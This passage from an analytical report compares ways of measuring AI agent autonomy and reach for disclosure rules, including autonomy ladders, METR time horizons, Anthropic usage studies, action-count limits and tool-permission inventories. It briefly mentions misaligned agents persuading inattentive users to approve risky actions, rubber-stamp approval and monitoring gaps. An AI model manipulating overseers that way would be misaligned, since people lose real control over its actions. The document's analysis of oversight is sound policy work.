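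*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rates a system by how much of its program the model controls. At the lowest of five levels, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has already written. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, it also decides which step to take next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems that can do this beyond preset constraints, because such systems could override human control.

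Mitchell and colleagues expect users to have less input as the level rises, but a program can let a model write and run code and still consult a person at every step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source application, GPT-Academic, that works this way. It would be at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it can run arbitrary code, but around level 1 or 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale and about A.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's because it always consults its user.

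Level numbers don't match across scales either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares four autonomy scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2. A law that required disclosure "from level 3" would cover different products depending on which scale its drafters meant.

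A single product often spans several levels of the same scale. Staufer and colleagues rated 30 widely used agents on Feng and colleagues' scale. They put OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Perplexity's Comet, an agent in a web browser, at levels 4 to 5. They put HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to automate routine work, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets up an agent and at level 5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers.

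In some systems, autonomy is a setting. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that help dispatchers run a mine. For each type of situation, the operator can set each agent to suggest actions, wait for approval or act automatically. With four agents and ten types of situation, there would be 40 settings to report. A transparency rule could use the highest level of autonomy among them, but that might be the setting for something trivial.

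### How evaluators assign a level

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues based their ratings on public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. This is enough for a survey, but a disclosure rule would need a way to check what developers say about their own products. Researchers have proposed either running the agent with a helper standing by or reading its code.

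Feng and colleagues call the first method assisted evaluation. The evaluators choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, T. In the first round, the agent works alone, and if its score reaches T, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a user joins the next round as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on, and the help given is recorded. The user's role when the score first reaches T determines the agent's level. The user can be a person or another AI system. Because reaching level 1 takes five rounds, evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

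Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 85% when a user also answers its questions. The same agent is at level 3 if the threshold T is 80%, level 4 if T is 70% and level 5 if T is 60%. Harder tasks would lower its level as a higher threshold does, so a regulator would have to fix both the tasks and the threshold before comparing two agents.

A more serious problem is that the method finds the least help an agent needs, which may not be the help its design calls for. A capable agent that normally asks for advice but can finish without it would pass the first round and count as level 5, even though it regularly stops to consult its users. An unreliable agent might need constant help to reach T, and so count as level 1, even if its owner leaves it running unattended and accepts its mistakes. Replacing an agent's model with a better one could also raise its level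 without changing the user's role, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' principle that autonomy is separate from capability.

Evaluators could better measure the autonomy an agent was designed to have by keeping the user available throughout and counting how often the agent stops to consult them, whether or not it needs to. This would at least distinguish agents that consult the user from those that don't.

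Cihon and colleagues developed the second method, code inspection. They read an agent's orchestration code, which is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and determines when it stops. They score two attributes for impact and three for oversight:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any action that code can perform |
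| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | A protected container on the machine | The internet and the machine itself |
| Oversight: orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible but finite | No set end |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

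Many of these scores come from a single line of code. In AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, a setting called "human_input_mode" can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight had the highest score for actions, and seven never requested user input.

Code inspection is safe and takes few resources because nobody has to run the agent. It also avoids the circularity of measuring influence by reading a system's private reasoning, because an inspector needs the developer's code but not the system's written reasoning or internals.

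Although the scores are based on code, they are not fully reliable. Agreement among the three researchers was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The researchers also found it hard to distinguish logs that help a programmer from information that helps a user. The code may show that an agent consults a person but not how little that person sees. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while many others work unsupervised. Even with "always", an agent can carry on after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply.

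Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer depends on what kind of action needs approval. A single approval before a bank transfer may give a person more control than a hundred approvals of mouse clicks, so counting approvals is not enough to measure autonomy.

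### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue each agent with an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which it may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation organisation METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

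To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea is based on the safety case, in which a company argues that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the autonomy case, it would issue the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a new version of the agent or the argument.

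A certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings. Changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would have to apply again, though a minor update might get a quicker review. For example, a new tool for editing a database could create situations in which the agent should ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it divides work with its user. A company that replaced its model every few months would often have to renew its certificates.

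A certificate would suit a disclosure rule in one respect, because the agent's level would be known before it acted. But assisted evaluation is poor evidence of an agent's maximum level. To establish that an agent stays at level 3, an evaluator must show that it still consults its user when it could finish alone, and assisted evaluation only measures how much help it needs. Soder and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI agents had no authorisation scheme comparable to the British one for cars, and they called measuring agent autonomy an open research question.

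### Where autonomy and influence come apart

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to act intentionally. Agency grows with an agent's access to tools. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing many sums unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. If autonomy alone determined disclosure, the calculator agent would require more disclosure than the agent with many tools.

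Cihon and colleagues scored a real pair of this kind. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only preset tools and runs in a protected container. GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code directly on the machine. AutoTx therefore has more autonomy but less access than GPT-Academic. We can't tell from this which has more influence, since one preset tool may matter a great deal if it can send money.

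Feng and colleagues designed the ladder to help developers decide how users and agents should work together, and they treat tools as a separate matter, so these limits are not mistakes. They become a problem when the ladder is used as a proxy for influence. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ladder includes no procedure for judging an agent's capabilities or the consequences of giving it more autonomy.

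Zheng and colleagues, who all work at ExxonMobil, propose two scales. One rates what an agent can do, and the other rates what the company allows it to do. The agent's capability limits how high its permission level can be, and the company chooses a level within that limit by considering the risk, whether people can undo the agent's actions and who would be accountable. At the third permission level, a person supervises and either approves each action or can reverse or mitigate it. At the fourth, actions may be irreversible and nobody approves them individually. Saving code to a shared project counts as reversible, but sending commands to a chemical plant does not. Taking reversibility into account brings the levels closer to measuring influence, because a mistake that people can easily undo usually makes less difference.

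A person's approval may also do little to constrain an agent. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and about misaligned agents that gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. Suppose the company with the invented purchasing agent made a clerk approve every order. If the agent spent its full 24 million dollars a year on orders averaging 200 dollars, the clerk would have to review 120,000 orders a year, or 480 on each of 250 working days. In an eight-hour day, that allows one minute per order. The agent would be classed at a lower level, but its purchases might hardly change. Usage data can show how often people approve actions and how long agents run between approvals. Anthropic has begun to study agents this way.

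Feng and colleagues make a similar point about companies' safety rules. An agent that can earn money on its own is at level 5, and one that can do so only after a user clicks to approve is at level 4, but the risks are similar. If level 5 brought a duty to disclose, a developer could avoid it by adding the click. Soder and colleagues hope that legal levels would encourage developers to add real points of control, such as approval of financial transactions, and some developers would. A regulator would still need to check whether users ever refused approval.

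Feng and colleagues count any entity that makes the initial request, human or not, as the "user", so a chatbot that calls on a medical agent is that agent's user. The medical agent could be at level 1, acting only on the chatbot's instructions, even if no person is involved in its work. For public oversight, the relevant level is the one measured from the nearest human.

### The three invented systems on the ladders

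To assign the invented systems a level of autonomy, we assume that the purchasing agent chooses its own steps from a fixed set of tools and asks before going over its limit. We also assume that the research agent writes and runs code for experiments, and that its researchers comment on its plans.

| System | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
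| Chat assistant | Level 1 | A.1 | Lowest of five |
| Purchasing agent | Level 4 | A.4 | Fourth of five |
| Research agent | Level 3 | A.3 | Highest of five |

The ladders rank the two agents in different orders, but all of them place the chat assistant last. It has 100 million users and may well have the most influence of the three. Zheng and colleagues recognise that an agent which only gives advice can make human decisions worse, yet they place such agents at only the second of their five levels. A rule based on autonomy alone would require the least disclosure for the assistant, however many people changed their minds because of it.

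The research agent's level is also easy to change. If the laboratory let the agent run over a weekend without requiring it to consult anyone, it would move from level 3 to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' ladder, with the same model and tools. If the agent has a privacy interest, it would lose privacy because of the laboratory's decision.

The level is quite informative for someone who only wants to know what an agent did, because it indicates who else saw the agent's actions. A level 1 user was present for nearly all of them, but at level 5 the activity log may be the only record unless someone was watching.

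## Autonomy observed in use

An autonomy level describes what a developer designed an agent to do alone, but people may use the agent differently. They may turn off all approval requests in an agent designed to ask for them, or watch an agent designed to work independently and stop it every few minutes. Some developers now publish figures on how much their agents do alone in practice, and METR tests how much agents could handle.

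### Anthropic's study of agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. On the API, it sees individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, but cannot reliably link them into sessions.

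Claude classified the conversations because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them. A privacy-preserving tool then grouped similar cases and dropped any group with too few calls or customers. Many of the results are therefore Claude's ratings of its own work, although Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. The median turn is about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The figure fell somewhat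 after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions people do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. The records also can't show whether users were watching during turns they didn't interrupt.

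Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. About a third of its stops are to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% are to get approval or confirmation.

For the API, Claude rated 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions:

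| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In these examples, the most autonomous actions have the least risk. An agent that checks a server every few minutes can run for months without human involvement and hardly affect anything, while an agent that fetches one medical record on request could do serious harm by fetching the wrong one. But the riskiest group, hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic suspects that many of these cases were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

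About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

### Counting decisions, actions and parallel agents

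A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This breakdown is more informative than running time, because an agent can work for an hour on a plan its user has settled in detail.

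A prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The average was about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Differences in the work and the people explained part of this gap. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model family and the month, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

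The follow-up and the turn-length data in the earlier study both cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Agents are likely to have the most autonomy in non-interactive use.

Turn lengths also don't account for agents working in parallel. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (over 45 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This was possible because many researchers had at least four agents running at once. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so these hours don't mean the agents were directing the research.

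Anthropic has also published figures on its staff's use of agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised them in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

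The same figures show how little human supervision there can be. Monitoring software checked over a billion agent decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of these reached a human reviewer. A company can truthfully say that people supervise its agents even if software does nearly all the checking.

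### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability, by comparing AI agents with people on the same tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for the probability that it succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

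P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 73% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about an hour and a half.

The success probability in a time horizon is partly an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

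Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate and doesn't take the number literally. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

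METR had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The results had also become sensitive to the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. The researchers think these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,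 its staff found none of the designs useful.

Even with enough tasks, hours of human work are an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable.

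Whether a model crosses a legal threshold would also depend on how METR treats people's failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that taking them into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A model with a horizon of 6.5 hours would then measure between 8.3 and 9.6 hours, putting it over an eight-hour threshold even though the model itself had not changed.

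### Why the two kinds of hours don't compare

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports METR as finding that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

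In its February study, Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, then about 42 minutes. It concluded that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. If Anthropic made Claude run twice as fast, the turns would get shorter and the horizon would stay the same. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that worked through them all without stopping might run for days and still have a horizon of an hour.

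METR tests agents with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, so its results can't show how much independence people would give them in a real job. Better evidence that models could handle more autonomy comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

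Time horizons may also exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

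The time horizon is useful for a disclosure rule because it describes the model more than its operator, and outsiders can measure it without usage records. Its weakness is that it does not reflect how many people use the model.

### Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators count the actions of AI agents to guard against existential risks, such as human extinction. Osogami assumes that developers can exclude any action that would be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions could add up to a disaster.

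His basic rule is that an agent may take T actions in a row without a human once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk, whatever the state of the world when they begin. The general version has three parts: a set Z₀ of sequences already known to have very low risk, a measure d of the distance between sequences, and a permitted step ε. A new sequence z is acceptable if

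min d(z, z₀) ≤ ε, taking the minimum over all z₀ in Z₀

In Osogami's example, Z₀ contains the sequences of up to 1,000 actions, d is the difference in length between two sequences, and ε is 1. An agent may therefore take up to 1,001 actions by itself. If it hasn't finished by then, it can consult a human and continue under careful supervision. After a long enough period without trouble, Z₀ expands to include sequences of 1,001 actions, and the limit rises to 1,002.

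The rule works only if risk changes gradually, so that a sequence close to a very safe one is never much more dangerous. Osogami states this as a mathematical assumption and accepts that only experience can test it.

The distance could also measure novelty. Osogami mentions dynamic time warping, which compares sequences while allowing for parts that run faster or slower. With this measure, an agent might be free to repeat a familiar routine 5,000 times but need permission for 50 steps in a new order. He thinks length is more practical for regulators because it applies to almost any agent.

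Osogami prefers counting an agent's actions to measuring the computation it uses while it works, because the total computation is hard to define. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, or learn to do in one step what used to take a long search. Other safety research judges an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Osogami argues that nobody can define or observe the relevant state in an open-ended setting, whereas developers know which actions they have allowed and an agent can record the ones it takes.

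Under his proposal, developers would tell a regulator which actions an agent may take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. This would be a form of transparency that doesn't require reading the agent's reasoning. It could become proportional if developers had to disclose more about agents with higher limits.

The evidence would be hard to collect. As with empowerment, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. If each extra action required a week of observation, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 actions would take about 19 years. Osogami wants to slow the growth of autonomy, but a regulator would probably allow bigger steps and so rely more on the assumption that risk changes gradually.

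Developers could also keep the count low by packing many commands into one script and calling it a single action. Osogami would let developers define the actions and how they are counted, and expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. A regulator would need to set at least some of the definitions itself. For agents that work together, he would count the actions of the whole group, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

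Anthropic objects to rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, but experienced users' behaviour gives its argument some support. Osogami's limit is less demanding because it requires a human only after T actions. Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt, so a limit of 1,000 would hardly affect its ordinary use. The limit would matter more for agents that run unattended, provided that the human at the end of each sequence reviews the actions before letting the agent continue.

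Osogami claims that the number of dangerous possibilities grows as action sequences get longer, though he doesn't treat length as a direct measure of risk. This is reasonable for a safety limit, but length is weak evidence of influence, since an agent can take 1,000 actions to tidy files or one action to send a company's savings to the wrong account.

### Who sets the numbers and who sees them

How much autonomy an agent appears to have depends partly on its users and default settings. Automatic approval is more than twice as common among the most experienced users of Claude Code as among new ones. Anthropic describes autonomy in use as the combined result of the model, the user and the product. If observed autonomy determined which models' reasoning inspectors could read, a model could lose privacy because its users had become more skilled.

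Outsiders also depend on developers for records of how agents are used. Even Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work after it leaves the API. To protect privacy, Anthropic also excludes tasks that only a few customers do, so an unusual agent with a lot of influence might not appear in the published figures.

Access for independent evaluators helps, but developers may still control what the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable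 to that of its own risk assessment teams. A disclosure rule based on usage would need similar access for outside evaluators, because otherwise each developer would report its own score.

### The three invented systems in use

Suppose the purchasing agent's orders again average 200 dollars, so it places 10,000 in a row before reaching its monthly limit. Suppose also that the research agent works overnight between meetings with its researchers. The other figures in the table are invented too. The last column counts each order, tool call or reply to a user as one action.

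| System | Longest time without a human | Time horizon of its model | Actions in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 30 seconds | 5 hours | 1 |
| Purchasing agent | 1 month | 2 hours | 10,000 |
| Research agent | 12 hours | Over 16 hours | 3,000 |

The purchasing agent ranks first in running time and actions but last in time horizon, because it repeats an easy task. The research agent has the longest time horizon, followed by the chat assistant, which never uses most of that capability. The chat assistant ranks last in running time and actions because each of its 100 million users starts a new turn with every message.

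The purchasing agent's action count is also easy to change. If the agent spent its 2 million dollars on a single order from one supplier, the count would fall from 10,000 to one, and that decision could matter more to the supplier than all the small orders combined.

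## Tools, permissions and resources

A count of actions does not distinguish a 200-dollar order from a 2-million-dollar order. To tell them apart, an inspector has to know what each action can do, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) calls the set of actions an agent can take its action space. An inventory of the action space lists what an agent could do, so it measures power more than influence and is available on the agent's first day.

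### Where an agent's reach comes from

A language model by itself only produces text. A tool is a function, such as searching a database or sending an email, that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it. Many tools need a credential, such as a password or an access token, which gives the agent access to an account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular folder. A credential's scope is the set of permissions it grants.

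Scopes are often much broader than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in "repositories". One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can change things. If the user only wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools. For a user with 50 repositories, the token allows up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, while the task needs two.

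A list of tools is not detailed enough, because an email tool that can write to anyone has the same name as one that can write only to colleagues. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a developer can limit access, including which tools the agent can see, what it may enter into them (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data they return, and how much authority it can pass on to another agent.

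Some agents also control resources, mainly money and computing time. The right to start other agents is easy to underestimate. Suppose the invented research agent may start two helpers, each of which may start two more, and so on. The tenth round alone would add 1,024 agents. If a configuration file records only that the agent may start others, an inspector also needs to know the cap on the total number.

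Most of this information is in configuration files, which show what the operator allows, and in logs, which show what the agent did:

| Source of reach | Count from configuration files | Count from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools switched on | Tools called, and how often |
| Credentials | Permissions in each scope | Permissions used |
| Money | Limits per order and per month | Money committed |
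| Computing | Maximum processor hours | Processor hours used |
| Other agents | Maximum number, and the permissions they receive | Number started, and what they did |

None of these counts requires access to the agent's written reasoning or internals.

Permissions also differ in importance. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). They multiply each weight by the number of minutes an agent holds that permission. In their example, an agent repairing code has read access for 12 minutes and write access for only the last six, which comes to 12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30 units. Holding both for 20 minutes would come to 80 units, though the repair might be identical.

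Parkinson and colleagues accept that the weights' absolute values are arbitrary but think their order need not be. The weights don't reflect confidentiality, so reading a patient's file and reading a lunch menu both count as 1. Their full scheme accounts for confidentiality separately, by counting further permissions more heavily once an agent has had access to private data.

### Stein's study of 177,436 tools

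Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more.

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not servers or didn't clearly define their tools, which left 19,388 servers. They offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

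Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three types, adapted from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which came out of a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency. The model also classified each server as narrow if it gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's software, or general if it lets an agent use something like a web browser or a whole computer.

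Human experts labelled samples of tools and servers without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools, which were classified as perception, reasoning or action, but on only 72% of servers, which were classified as narrow or general. Chance-corrected agreement among raters on the server labels was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To estimate how much people used the tools, Stein counted monthly downloads from two large software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. For servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were for servers that could take actions. Stein attributes the shift mainly to tools for operating browsers and computers.

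These are shares of downloads, not of calls. One download might lead to a million calls or none, and a developer may add a download each time they set up a coding agent on a new virtual machine. Stein also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a server with 5 perception tools and 15 action tools just to read files adds 15 uses of action tools. The rise is good evidence that people are installing servers that can do more, but weaker evidence about what agents do with them.

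The study also covers only public tools. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, so some of the most consequential tools are probably missing. Even so, the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a work task and then to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Workers surveyed for O\*NET report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where below 50 is low stakes and above 75 is high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but finance departed from this pattern, with more high-stakes tools.

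The O\*NET ratings are a rough guide at best. In a compilation by the website Singulariki, *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* (2026), bicycle repairers score 4.79 out of 5, slightly above chief executives at 4.75. The repairers' high score is partly reasonable, because a badly fitted brake can kill someone, but few people would say that they have more influence than chief executives. Software developers score 2.55, or about 39 on a scale of 0 to 100, which would make their work low stakes even though one developer's mistake can stop a hospital's computers.

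A tool's stakes can also differ from the rating of the occupation it is used in. Stein found that medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions, though both tasks belong to high-stakes occupations. A general-purpose tool has no fixed stakes, since the same browser can be used to order lunch or transfer someone's savings. As general-purpose tools spread, it will be harder to tell what agents do from a list of their tools.

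### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents by efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. The grade depends on how much impact the agent can have within its environment and how consequential that environment is. In a simulated environment, the agent acts only inside a contained world that people can often reset. In a mediated one, it affects the outside world only through people. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly.

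| Environment | No impact (the agent only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If we number the degrees of impact and the environments from 1 to 3, each grade in the matrix, apart from the column of zeros, is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. Moving from a simulated to a mediated environment therefore raises the grade by the same amount as moving from constrained to intermediate impact.

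The definitions don't imply that these steps are equal, and changing them can change the ranking. Comprehensive control of a simulation is E.3, while constrained impact through people is E.2. Suppose we instead multiply impact by environment, and count a mediated environment as five times as consequential as a simulated one. The simulation then scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the mediated system 1 × 5 = 5, which reverses their order. The new order seems more sensible, at least if the simulation is a video game and the other system gives medical advice. The choice of weights therefore matters even for a disclosure threshold, which requires only a ranking.

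Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They also suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility. Because the matrix omits scale, an assistant gets the same grade whether it has one user or 100 million.

The hypothetical purchasing agent doesn't fit any of the three environments (simulated, mediated and physical). It places real orders, needs no person to carry them out, and never handles an object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3, describing its environment as primarily mediated even though it could also act directly through software. If we also classify the purchasing agent's environment as mediated and rate its impact as intermediate, it is at E.3 too. If we count direct action online as physical, it rises to E.4, the same level as a self-driving Waymo car. Many of today's agents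 act directly online, so a regulator would need to add a fourth environment.

### An inventory of the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent has eight permissions and uses its full 2 million dollars in a month. Suppose also that it can return standard goods for a fee but not goods made to the company's measurements. Its inventory might look like this:

| Permission | Uses in the month | Dollars committed | Irreversible uses |
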